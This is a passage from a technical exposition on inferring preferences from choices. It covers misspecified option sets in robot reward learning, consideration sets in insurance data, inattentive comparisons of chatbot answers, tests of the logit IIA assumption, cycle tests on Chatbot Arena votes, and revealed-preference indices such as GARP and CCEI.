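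One trial in this class had a regret of 24.7, which is half of the class's total. No trial exceeded 1.7 in the fourth class or 1.2 in the third, and the median regret was zero in all five classes. This class's mean of 2.06 is therefore a rough figure, although the danger itself follows from the formula.

The first two classes have exactly opposite regrets, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. Suppose that swapping the real set $C_H$ and the assumed set $C_R$ always gives an equally likely pair, and that the person would pick the same option from both sets. Let $R(C)$ be the robot's reward if it treats this pick as a choice from $C$. The regret is $R(C_H) - R(C_R)$ for the original pair and $R(C_R) - R(C_H)$ for the swapped pair, so the average is zero. Swapping the sets in the third class gives another member of that class, so its mean is also close to zero.

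The shopper example does not meet the second condition, because she would have bought the cheap peanuts if she had seen them. The first condition is doubtful too. Designers usually assume that people could have done anything physically possible, so their mistakes are mostly to include options that people did not have.

### Is it safer to assume too many options?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the harmless second class more likely and the disastrous fifth class less likely. But their one test with a realistic human bias counts against this advice. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The robot's assumed set had one extra path, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The person had to show a long path through some lava, the robot treated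 the lava-free path as rejected, and the regret was 0.67.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant*. They studied people who teach a robot arm by steering it with a joystick, which is hard for beginners and many disabled users. In their example, someone wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but even at her best she spills three-quarters of it.

Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether she wants to keep the coffee in the cup or spill it. Each quarter of a cup spilled lowers the value of a demonstration by 1 if she wants to keep the coffee, and raises it by 1 if she wants to spill it. She can only spill 75% or 100% of the cup, and she spills 75% in every demonstration.

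| Spills that the robot assumes were possible | Chance that she wants the cup upright, after one demonstration | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 75%, 100% (correct) | 73% | 99% |
| 50%, 75%, 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% | 5% | Under 0.01% |

The error comes from assuming she had better options than she really had. Including the full spill among her options helps, because it is worse than what she did.

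Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for people who never make mistakes. The best option in the real set is also the best in any subset that contains it, so an assumed set that is too small never rules out the true reward. At worst the robot learns nothing, as in the first row. An assumed set that is too large can leave the robot certain of the wrong reward.

They also prove that assuming too many options makes the robot overconfident, whereas in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it usually made the robot too unsure. The results differ because the analyses use different assumptions about mistakes. If people never err, an extra option can only rule out possible rewards. In the logit formula, which allows for mistakes, an extra option can also cancel evidence. Adding the 50% spill to the correct set returns the robot from 73% to undecided, and adding still better options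 then makes it confident of the wrong answer.

People who are trying to teach the robot avoid their worst options, so it can't wait for them to demonstrate everything they are capable of. If someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and prefers tilting at odds of 148 to 1, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey's method therefore generates the alternatives by adding small random errors to each demonstration and looking for similar movements that need fewer or steadier joystick commands. It assumes that these sloppier or simpler movements were the person's only alternatives.

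Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm. The estimated weights were closer to the true ones than those from a standard method that treats every movement as possible, and the arm then performed the tasks better. However, the researchers designed the tasks so that people couldn't demonstrate what they wanted, which is when assuming too many options does harm. The new method would misread an expert who could hold the cup level but tilts it slightly on purpose. Its guarantee also applies only if the person could have made all the generated movements. If one of them is better than anything the person could do, the assumed set overlaps the real one, as in the worst of the five classes.

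### Disliked or never considered

Economists call the options that a person weighs up the consideration set, which can be much smaller than the set of available options. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) give examples such as a computer buyer who has never heard of most models and an English patient whose doctor mentioned only some of the hospitals.

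Suppose 20% of shoppers buy the cheap peanuts. Perhaps everyone notices them and 20% prefer them, or perhaps only 20% notice them and all of those shoppers prefer them. If noticing is unrelated to taste, we can learn from the data only the product of the share who notice the peanuts and the share who prefer them. The same was true of the chatbot answers that users liked and copied.

To separate preferences from consideration, many researchers use a model that Manski proposed in 1977. Each option enters the consideration set with its own probability, independently of the others, and at least one default option is always in the set. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, warns that researchers often adopt assumptions about consideration to get a single answer, not because they know how people narrow down their options.

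### What a minimum size can tell

Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person considers at least a minimum number of options. The set of options a person considers may depend on their tastes in any way.

If everyone considers at least two of three options, A, B and C, then anyone who picks A prefers it to at least one other option and so doesn't rank it last. If 50% of people pick A, at most half the population can rank it last. But the data don't show that anybody ranks A first, because everyone might like C best and those who picked A or B might have overlooked it.

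In general, if there are $n$ options and everyone considers at least $m$ of them, each person picks one of their $n - m + 1$ favourites. So for any group of options $K$,

$$\Pr(\text{pick is in } K) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one of the } n-m+1 \text{ favourites is in } K).$$

The left side comes from the data and the right side from a model of preferences. Preferences that violate any of these inequalities are ruled out. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that all the remaining preferences are compatible with the data, so the same data and assumptions cannot narrow the range further. If $m$ is 1, the right side is always 1 and the data do not rule out any preferences.

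The researchers applied the method to 111,890 American households that bought car insurance. Each household chose a deductible, the amount it must pay out of its own pocket after an accident, from five levels between $100 and $1,000. Prices and accident risks varied between households, and one distribution of risk aversion had to satisfy the inequalities for all of them. The researchers assumed that each household considered at least three deductibles.

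A household with average risk aversion would pay an estimated $62 to $307, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Two models that fully specify how households come to consider certain deductibles gave much narrower ranges. The extra payment was $115 to $117 in the first model, where households consider random sets of deductibles, and $211 to $216 in the second, a version of Manski's model. Although narrow, these ranges are nearly $100 apart, and the data are inconsistent with the first model.

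The households' choices are also evidence that many of them did not consider every deductible. The company charged as much to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as to lower it from $200 to $100. A household willing to pay that price for the first $50 of extra cover should be willing to pay it again for the next $100, so almost nobody should choose $200. Yet 15.2% of households did, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Logit and mixed logit models cannot produce this pattern if everyone considers all five deductibles, but it is easy to explain if some households never considered $100 or $250.

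Barseghyan and colleagues further assume that the number of deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its risk aversion, and on that basis estimate that at least 76% of households considered fewer than five. This figure depends on their model of how households value insurance. People may have picked $200 for a reason the model leaves out, such as a rule of thumb about how much they could pay at short notice.

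The bounds also need choices that are not too noisy. The researchers added random variation to households' valuations. When its standard deviation was a tenth of the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the range for average risk aversion hardly changed. When it was half the gap, the data no longer ruled out that every household was indifferent to risk.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

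To get a single estimate, an analyst needs more information about how people form their consideration sets. Direct evidence is the most convincing. Barseghyan and colleagues cite studies that used brand awareness surveys, web browsing records, and vending machine stock counts.

Without evidence of the option set, researchers often use exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that a factor affects one thing but not another. For example, a study of computer purchases assumed that advertising affects which computers people know about but not how much they like them, and that a computer's features affect how much people like it but not whether they know about it.

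Exclusion restrictions may not be enough. If advertising raises the peanuts' share from 20% to 40%, the analyst learns that twice as many shoppers noticed them, but the proportion who noticed could have risen from 20% to 40% or from 50% to 100%. To tell which, the analyst also needs a group known to have noticed the peanuts, or a formula for how liking depends on price. The restrictions can also be false, since an advertisement may make people like a product more, and a price cut may draw their attention to it.

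Other methods assume that consideration is independent of preferences, given what the analyst observes about each person. One uses asymmetries in how prices affect market shares. If everyone considers every product, and a dollar matters equally whichever product it is spent on, raising A's price by a dollar changes B's share as much as raising B's price by a dollar changes A's. This symmetry can fail when a product's price also affects whether people notice it, and the size of the failure gives the analyst information about attention. Another method uses repeated choices by the same person. If people never lose an option once they have had it, everything a person has bought before is still available. In a logit model, IIA then lets the analyst estimate the weights from those options alone.

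*Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (Barseghyan and Molinari, 2023) uses a weaker form of independence. It allows two types of household: one dislikes risk because each further dollar lost hurts more than the last, and the other exaggerates small probabilities. The two types may consider different options, but within a type, the options a household considers must not depend on how strong its dislike or exaggeration is.

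To see why this helps, look at households that choose the cheapest insurance, and suppose the price changes slightly. The ones that switch are those whose risk aversion $\nu$ makes them indifferent at the current price, provided they consider both options. So

$$\text{rate of switching} \;\propto\; f(\nu) \times \Pr(\text{considers both}),$$

where $f(\nu)$ is how common that level of risk aversion is. If the second factor is the same at every level, comparing the switching rates at different prices gives the shape of $f$. The shares must add up to one, which gives its scale if prices vary enough to cover every level. But if cautious households are less likely to consider the cheapest insurance, the analyst will wrongly conclude that there are few cautious households.

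Barseghyan and Molinari observe two choices per household, one deductible for collisions and another for damage such as theft or fire, and use the two prices together to separate the types. Besides independence, the full argument requires each household to have the same attitude to risk in both choices, the two prices to vary separately, and the chances of considering certain combinations of deductibles to satisfy further conditions. For their estimates from 7,736 households, they also assume that both types are equally likely to consider each combination, and that everyone considers the cheapest one.

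The same calculation also works with the most expensive combination in place of the cheapest. If the two results differ, at least one assumption is wrong. But independence is hard to defend when an insurance agent shows low deductibles mainly to cautious customers. The bounds from a minimum size still hold in that case, but in Barseghyan and colleagues' simulations they became wider when consideration depended on risk aversion.

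### Differences that people do not notice

A person can also see both options and miss the difference between them. A reader may compare two fluent answers, one of which contains a subtle error, and pick almost at random. Xing models this by writing the log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j).$$

The values $v_i$ and $v_j$ are those the reader would give the two answers after careful thought. The nonnegative multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ describes how much of the difference between them the reader notices, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default leaning, perhaps towards the longer answer or the one shown first. If $\beta_{ij}$ is the same for every pair and there are no leanings, attention only changes the scale of the values. In the earlier example, the fitted scores ranked B above A because attention differed between pairs.

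Suppose 55% of readers choose one answer over another, so the log odds are about 0.2. The answers may differ in value by 0.2, with readers noticing the whole difference, or by 4, with readers noticing only a twentieth of it. The Bradley–Terry model infers the same small difference in both cases. The second case is much more serious for a developer, because the worse answer may contain a dangerous mistake that most readers overlooked.

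Comparisons alone cannot determine how much better one answer is than another, or even which is better. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, the default leanings $\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$ fit the choices perfectly. If 73% of readers prefer A to B, the log odds $\ell_{ij}$ are 1. With no leaning, A may be better by 1 with full attention, or by 10 with a tenth of the attention. A may even be worse by 5, with a tenth of the attention and a leaning of 1.5 towards A. If leanings are ruled out, the answer that most readers prefer must be the better one, but it could be better by any amount. A larger neural network trained on the same comparisons would not resolve this ambiguity.

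Low attention also makes data less informative. Even if readers have no leanings and the developer knows how attentive they are, the number of comparisons needed to find the better of two answers grows with the inverse square of attention. To keep the chance of error below 5%, the developer needs at least 81 comparisons if the log odds are 0.2 in either direction. If readers notice only a tenth as much, the log odds fall to 0.02 and the minimum rises to 8,100.

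Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide, and tests the idea on an existing experiment in which the true differences were known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is far more than the choice did but still little for a single trial.

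In the experiment, the same difference in angle affected the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step in the true difference. Xing notes that people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

Response times have not been shown to distinguish equally good answers from answers with a difference the reader missed. The participants were judging the angles of bars they could see in full, rather than stating preferences. A reader who overlooks an error sees two similar answers, and may take as long as someone comparing two equally good ones. A developer could test for this directly by showing a random half of the readers the answers with the conflicting passages marked. If these readers don't split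 evenly but the others do, the others probably missed something.

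## Testing whether one set of weights fits every option set

The most direct check is to divide the option sets into two groups, fit the weights separately to each group, and compare them. Suppose a hotel site separates searches with cheap results from searches with expensive results. The estimated weight on an extra star is 0.80 in the cheap group, with a standard error of 0.10, and 1.10 in the expensive group, with a standard error of 0.12. If the groups contain different people, the two estimates are independent, and the difference divided by its standard error is

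$$z = \frac{1.10 - 0.80}{\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.12^2}} = 1.92.$$

If the true weights were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold ($z = 1.96$). The weights may still differ, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.61. If the true difference were 0.30, the test would detect it only about half the time with samples of this size, but 97% of the time with samples four times as large.

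An analyst with ten features who tests each weight separately has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A joint test avoids this. With $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$ for the two lists of estimates and $V_1$ and $V_2$ for their covariance matrices, the statistic is

$$W = (\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_2)^\top (V_1 + V_2)^{-1} (\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_2).$$

If the true weights are equal and the samples are large, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight. When the same people appear in both groups, the formula must also account for the correlation between the two estimates.

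### Different weights or different noise

Logit weights are measured relative to the noise in people's choices, so a difference in noise changes all of them by the same factor. Suppose every weight is 1.375 times as large in the expensive group as in the cheap group, with the weight on price going from −0.0200 to −0.0275 per dollar. Visitors in both groups would then pay the same amount for an extra star, say $40. We would see this pattern if people had the same tastes but chose more carefully when more money was at stake. With enough data, the joint test would still reject the hypothesis that the two groups' weights are equal.

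To deal with this, the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed in 1993 that the analyst fit both groups with the same weights, except that one extra number $\lambda$ multiplies all the weights in the second group. If this model fits much worse than two separate sets of weights, the trade-offs differ. If it fits about as well, the analyst can then test whether $\lambda$ is 1. With $d$ weights, the test of the trade-offs has $d - 1$ degrees of freedom, so it needs at least two weights. We could not tell from the star weights of 0.80 and 1.10 alone whether tastes or noise had changed.

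Whether a difference in noise matters depends on how the weights will be used. A site can estimate how much people would pay for a star from the trade-offs alone, but to forecast bookings it also needs the right amount of noise.

### Standard errors for reweighted choices

Inverse probability weighting also makes ordinary standard errors too small, because the usual formulas count a choice with a weight of 50 as 50 separate choices. In the strongly sorted pet shop, 12 dog people had a weight of 50 each. If one of them unexpectedly picks a cat when no fish is offered, the weighted dog share without a fish falls from 62.5% to 56.25%, while the share with a fish stays at 62.5%. The ordinary formula gives this difference a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so $z$ is about 2.6, and one visitor's choice would lead the analyst to report that the fish had an effect.

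The robust, or sandwich, formula estimates the variance as

$$H^{-1} \Big( \sum_n w_n^2\, s_n s_n^\top \Big) H^{-1}.$$

Here $w_n$ is the weight on a choice, $s_n$ is the chosen option's features minus their expected values under the model, and $H$ measures how sharply the weighted log-likelihood curves at its peak. The ordinary formula uses $H^{-1}$ alone. Squaring the weights accounts for the large influence of a few people. In the pet shop, the robust standard error is 12.7 points and $z$ is only 0.5. This standard error is rough because it depends on 12 dog people in one option set and four cat people in the other. It also treats the propensities as known. An analyst can include the uncertainty about them by resampling people at random many times and repeating the whole procedure each time.

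### Dropping an option and refitting

If everyone in the data had the same options, the analyst has no groups of option sets to compare. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, showed how to create a smaller set artificially. Under IIA, people who picked something other than option $k$ should have chosen among the remaining options as if $k$ had never been there. The analyst fits the weights to all the data, removes everyone who picked $k$, deletes $k$ from the option set, and fits the weights again. The statistic is

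$$T = (\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_C)^\top \big[V_A - V_C\big]^{-1} (\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_C),$$

where $C$ is the full set and $A$ is the smaller one. Only weights that both fits can estimate enter the formula. It subtracts the covariance matrices instead of adding them because the two fits share data. When the logit model is true, the full fit is the most precise available, and the variance of the difference is then exactly $V_A - V_C$. For example, a weight of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.06 in the full fit and 0.62 with a standard error of 0.10 in the smaller fit gives a difference of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.08.

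Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. Electric and gas dryers probably have more in common with each other than with having no dryer, so they dropped the no-dryer option and refitted the weights. The weight on running costs nearly tripled, while the weight on the purchase price barely changed. The implied rate at which households discounted future savings fell from about 120% a year to about 40%. $T$ was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, and a value that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time if the model were right. Hausman and McFadden cautioned that the choice of features could be at fault rather than IIA. They also could not identify households that had never been free to choose, such as any without access to gas.

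The test can miss a failure because it removes an option from the data without changing the options people had when they chose. Suppose 50 commuters drive, 25 take the blue bus and 25 take the red bus, and the model has only a constant for each option. After the analyst drops the red bus and its passengers, the estimated odds of driving rather than taking the blue bus are still two to one, as in the full fit, so the test detects no problem. But if the company withdrew the red bus, its passengers would switch to the blue one and the odds would become even. The test can detect this failure only through features that vary between commuters, such as travel time. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, notes that data can in principle refute the logit model even when everyone has the same options, but that such a test depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the model.

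Other versions of the test compare how well the two sets of weights explain the choices in the smaller set. The first, by McFadden, Train and Tye, treats the weights from the full set as fixed numbers, although they come from overlapping data, so it rejects too rarely. Horowitz removed the overlap by estimating the two sets of weights on separate halves of the sample, but the resulting test rejects too often.

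Small and Hsiao found a compromise. They also split the sample and fit the full set on both halves, then average the two results with weights $a$ and $1-a$. They compare this average with the fit to the smaller set on the second half. If $V_C$ and $V_A$ now stand for the variances in one half of the sample, the variance of the difference is

$$V_A + (2a^2 - 1)\,V_C.$$

The chi-squared threshold is correct when this equals $V_A$, so $a$ must be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Setting $a$ to 1 gives Horowitz's test, whose variance is too large. Setting it to 0 brings back the overlap and makes the variance too small.

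### True models rejected, false ones missed

Fry and Harris (1993), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, evaluated these tests on simulated choices among three options. The table gives their results for samples of 1,000 choices. In the middle column, the logit model was true, so a test with a 5% threshold should reject it 5% of the time. In the last column, two of the three options were similar, with a correlation of 0.5 between their random values. For this column, Fry and Harris first adjusted each test's threshold so that it would wrongly reject the logit model exactly 5% of the time. The ranges show how the results vary depending on which option was dropped.

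| Test | Rejects a true logit model | Detects that two options are similar |
|---|---|---|
| Hausman–McFadden | 8–9% | 0.4–13% |
| McFadden–Train–Tye | 0% | 18–71% |
| Horowitz | 26–27% | 4–6% |
| Small–Hsiao | 5–6% | 6–7% |

Small and Hsiao's test has the right rate of false alarms but detects the violation hardly more often than a test that rejects 5% of datasets at random. The McFadden–Train–Tye test can detect it 71% of the time, but only if the analyst uses the adjusted threshold and drops the option unlike the other two. Brooks, Fry and Harris (1995), in *The Size and Power Properties of Combining Choice Set Partition Tests*, later advised running every version of that test and rejecting IIA if any version rejects it.

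Fry and Harris also simulated people with fewer options than the analyst thinks. About 9% of choosers were captive to a single option, and the rest chose freely according to a logit model. With 1,000 choices, adjusted thresholds and some captives to each option, no test that drops an option detected the violation more than 27% of the time. Two tests designed for captive choosers detected it 50–75% of the time. But when all the captives were tied to the least popular option, the McFadden–Train–Tye test that drops that option detected the violation 83% of the time, while the two captivity tests detected it 55% and 6% of the time. When about half of the choosers were captive, the captivity tests rejected the logit model in at most 16% of samples of 1,000 choices, and they did no better than chance at detecting similar options.

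The Hausman–McFadden statistic $T$ can also be negative in a finite sample, even though a chi-squared variable cannot, because the estimated $V_A - V_C$ can have the wrong sign. Hausman and McFadden occasionally saw negative values, and *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) says that many other studies confirm that they occur. Fry and Harris counted negative values as support for IIA and thought that their frequency partly explained the test's poor results.

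Hausman and McFadden's own simulation had been more encouraging. With 1,000 observations, their test had almost exactly the right false alarm rate and was about as powerful as a test that used the correct alternative model. In *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, Cheng and Long (2007) found that the false alarm rate depends on how the explanatory variables are distributed, which may be why the two simulations disagree. According to Seshadri and Ugander, the tests in Cheng and Long's simulations often rejected true logit models even with very large samples. Cheng and Long concluded that tests based on dropping an option are unsatisfactory for applied work.

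A newer test doesn't require choosing which option to drop. If a logit model holds, the choice between $i$ and $j$ among people who picked either one follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same weights. Four options form six pairs, and three well-chosen pairs are enough to estimate all the weights. Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, test whether one set of weights can satisfy the equations for all six. They simulated four options with samples of 400 to 10,000 choices and several kinds of violation, including nested and mixed logits. Their test had an accurate false-alarm rate and was generally the best at detecting violations. Another of their tests, which compares a fit to pairs with the ordinary fit as Hausman and McFadden's test does, had an inaccurate false-alarm rate even in fairly large samples.

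Analysts can also use a parametric bootstrap, which replaces the textbook threshold with one from a simulation. They fit the logit model, generate many artificial datasets from it, and see how large the test statistic gets when the model is true. Amengual (2024) used this with a test for unexplained differences in people's weights, and it practically eliminated the gap between the test's actual and intended rates of false alarms.

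### How much data any test needs

A better test can reduce the number of choices needed only so far. Seshadri and Ugander recount that when Luce proposed his axiom, he roughly estimated that comparing the odds between two options in a pair and in a set of three would take thousands of choices. For example, if the options are equally popular and adding the third changes the odds between the other two by 10%, an analyst needs about 8,600 choices from each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

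Seshadri and Ugander studied what happens with many option sets. They asked how many choices the best possible test needs if it must work against every violation of at least a given size $\delta$, defined as the largest difference in the probability of any event between the true choices and the closest logit model. Let $d$ be the sum of the sizes of all the option sets under study. Apart from factors that depend on how the sets overlap, the number of choices must grow at least as fast as

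$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\delta^2}.$$

With $n$ items, $d$ is $n(n-1)$ for all pairs and $n2^{n-1}$ for all subsets:

| Option sets | $d$, 10 items | $\sqrt d$, 10 items | $d$, 20 items | $\sqrt d$, 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 90 | 9.5 | 380 | 19.5 |
| All subsets | 5,120 | 72 | 10,485,760 | 3,238 |

These values show how the required sample size grows, but they are not sample sizes themselves, because the bound contains an unknown constant. Going from 10 to 20 items roughly doubles $\sqrt d$ for pairs and multiplies it by 45 for all subsets. Seshadri and Ugander's bound for all subsets also has a logarithmic factor, which reduces the 45 to about 23, but the growth is still exponential.

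The proof constructs violations that are hard to detect. It starts with people who choose at random from every set, then changes the probabilities so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 55% of the time. Each item still wins half of its comparisons, and a logit fit with one value per item uses only those totals, so the fit does not change. With many option sets, an analyst can create many such loops and turn each in either direction. When the directions are unknown, a single choice from a set gives no evidence of a violation. A test needs several choices from the same set, and with $d$ combinations of set and pick, repeats become common only after about $\sqrt d$ choices. For the same reason, with 365 possible birthdays, two people in a group of 23 probably share one.

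Seshadri and Ugander suggest testing only the option sets that matter for the problem. For example, a site that only shows pairs can ignore violations in sets of 17. For pairs, Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, built a test that matches the best possible performance up to a constant factor. With $n$ items and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest violation it can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Quadrupling the number of items while keeping $k$ fixed halves that minimum, but requires about 16 times as many comparisons in total.

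### Adding up the log odds round a loop

The loops in that proof also provide a test. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log odds between two items equal the difference in their values, so the log odds round any loop must cancel:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = (v_A - v_B) + (v_B - v_C) + (v_C - v_A) = 0.$$

Conversely, Xing shows that if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of values reproduces them all exactly. This check does not depend on which features the analyst included.

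Suppose people compare each pair of three answers 100 times, and A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 60 times. Each majority has log odds of 0.41, so the sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41. For one set of weights to fit the first two results exactly, A would have to beat C 69% of the time. The standard error of the sum is 0.35, so the mismatch could easily be chance. With 400 comparisons of each pair and the same percentages, the standard error would be 0.18 and $z$ would be 2.3.

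With many items, testing each loop separately would produce many false alarms, so Xing uses the weighted least-squares fit described earlier to split all the log odds into a part that some set of values can explain and a cyclic part that no values can. In Xing's example, the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, so the sum round the loop is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5. If all pairs are equally common, the fit leaves an error of 5/3 on each pair. The squared errors add up to 8.3, which is 31% of the 27 that the squared log odds add up to, so the cyclic share is 31%.

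Xing applied this to votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Connecting 32 chatbots takes 31 pairs, so the other 43 each add an independent loop. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone makes this share greater than zero, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and reached the observed 4.2% in 0.8% of simulations ($p = 0.008$).

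No single score per chatbot can therefore explain these votes, but the misfit is small. Xing estimates that, after allowing for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote. A forecaster would lose about as much by predicting a 50% win rate when the true rate was 52%. The largest imbalance in any one loop was about three standard errors, which is unremarkable among so many loops.

The result also depends on how the analyst treats ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both chatbots, $p$ rose to 0.06 for the same pairs, and the excess was no longer significant when pairs with fewer comparisons were included. Changing the minimum number of decisive votes per pair mattered less: $p$ was 0.046 with a minimum of 50 and 0.008 with a minimum of 200.

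The scores could pass the test without measuring quality. If readers give each answer a fixed bonus for its format, the bonuses cancel around each loop just as true values do. Data without loops always pass, because some set of values will fit a chain of comparisons from A to B to C to D, whatever the results.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed similar tests for comparisons with numerical results, such as the margin of victory in a match. Kendall and Smith's older test (1940) counts triples of items in which the majority preferences form a cycle. It would find no cycle in the example of A, B and C above, because A beats both of the others. In a simulation with 30 items and 10 comparisons per pair, Singh and Davidov's test detected a violation 82% of the time, compared with 8% for Kendall and Smith's.

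Rarely compared pairs add noise that can hide a violation. In another simulation, Singh and Davidov placed the violation among heavily compared pairs. Their test detected it 11% of the time when it used every pair, and 68% of the time when it used only pairs with at least 10 comparisons. But dropping rarely compared pairs means missing any violation among them.

Singh and Davidov also tested nine seasons of NBA basketball and rejected a single scale of team strength in every season. But belonging to a loop in one season only weakly predicted belonging to one the next. Teams in a loop one season were in one again the next season 51% of the time, while other teams were in one the next season 39% of the time.

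When there are many items and few comparisons of each pair, a small number of loops is hard to distinguish from noise. Singh and Davidov's method for this case requires the analyst to name the suspect items in advance. They sketch a version for Bradley–Terry data, where each comparison records only a winner, but consider it unsatisfactory and describe finding a more powerful test as an open problem.

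Loops can also pass through larger option sets. Under IIA, the log odds of choosing a dog over a cat should be the same for visitors who see a fish and those who don't. In the original pet shop data, the log odds are 0 without a fish and 0.85 with one. The standard error of the difference is 0.11, so the test rejects a single set of values with a $z$ of about 8, although the whole difference comes from choice set confounding.

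## Testing for stable preferences and finding why a test fails

Tests built on the logit formula can fail because the formula is wrong, even if people's preferences are stable. Economists also have tests that assume no formula for value and check only whether fixed rankings of the options could explain the choices. If one of these tests fails, a wrong formula can't be the reason, but the analyst still has to work out whether the options changed people's preferences or different people faced different options.

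### One chooser and several budgets

The classic tests use spending, where the option set is every combination of goods a person can afford. This set changes whenever prices or the budget change. Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase | Cost of the same purchase in the other week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $9 |
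| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 |

In week 1 she bought 2 apples and 5 loaves when she could have bought 5 apples and 2 loaves and had $3 left. In week 2 she bought 5 apples and 2 loaves when she could have bought 2 apples and 5 loaves and had $3 left. As long as she would rather have more food than less, each choice implies that she prefers what she bought to the alternative, so no fixed ranking explains both choices.

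The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Let $x_t$ be the purchase at prices $p_t$. If $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$, she could afford $x_s$ when she bought $x_t$, so her choice reveals that she likes $x_t$ at least as much. These comparisons can form a chain from one purchase to another. GARP requires that whenever a chain leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$,

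$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s.$$

In other words, $x_t$ must not have been cheaper than $x_s$ when she bought $x_s$.

The test is based on a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 and that Andrews (2026) sets out in *Revealed Rationality*. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when all of them can be explained by some utility function in which more is always better. If the purchases pass, no other test of the same data can show that the shopper lacks stable preferences. But many utility functions usually fit, so passing does not determine her preference weights.

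Few people pass exactly, so researchers also measure how badly someone fails. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) ignores alternatives that would have used up nearly the whole budget. It counts $x_t$ as preferred to $x_s$ only if $x_s$ would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent on $x_t$. The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear, which is 9/12, or 0.75, in the example.

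The index can be 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose the shopper buys 4 apples and 4 loaves in week 1, which would cost $12 in either week. In week 2 she turns this combination down for 5 apples and 2 loaves, which would have cost $9 in week 1. This violates GARP, but the index is 1 because 4 apples and 4 loaves would take up her whole week 2 budget, so any cut in that budget puts them out of reach. Andrews proves that such ties almost never occur if the analyst draws prices at random from a continuous range and the chooser spends the whole budget. Money pump indices avoid the problem by measuring how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. Here, a trader who bought each combination at the other week's prices and sold it to her in the week she wanted it would make $3. But these indices can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

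The Houtman–Maks approach instead finds the single ranking that leaves the fewest choices unexplained. Liang's method for counting rankings gives the same answer when the penalty for each extra ranking is high enough. The Houtman–Maks measure and the CCEI can disagree. A shopper who makes one serious mistake in 25 weeks has only one unexplained choice but may have a low CCEI. If the mistakes are frequent but trivial, many choices are unexplained and the CCEI is near 1.

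A high score means little unless people choosing at random would score much lower. Either measure is informative only if the budgets cross, so that each allows purchases the other does not. If prices stay the same and the budget doubles, a person who spends the whole budget both times cannot violate GARP. In the table, the budgets cross at 4 apples and 4 loaves, and a violation requires buying fewer than 4 apples in week 1 and fewer than 4 loaves in week 2. A person who divides the money at random meets each condition a third of the time, and so violates GARP only 11% of the time. If the two prices were $1.00 and $1.10 instead, random spending would violate GARP about 23% of the time, but the CCEI could never fall below 0.91.

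### Budget tests on language models

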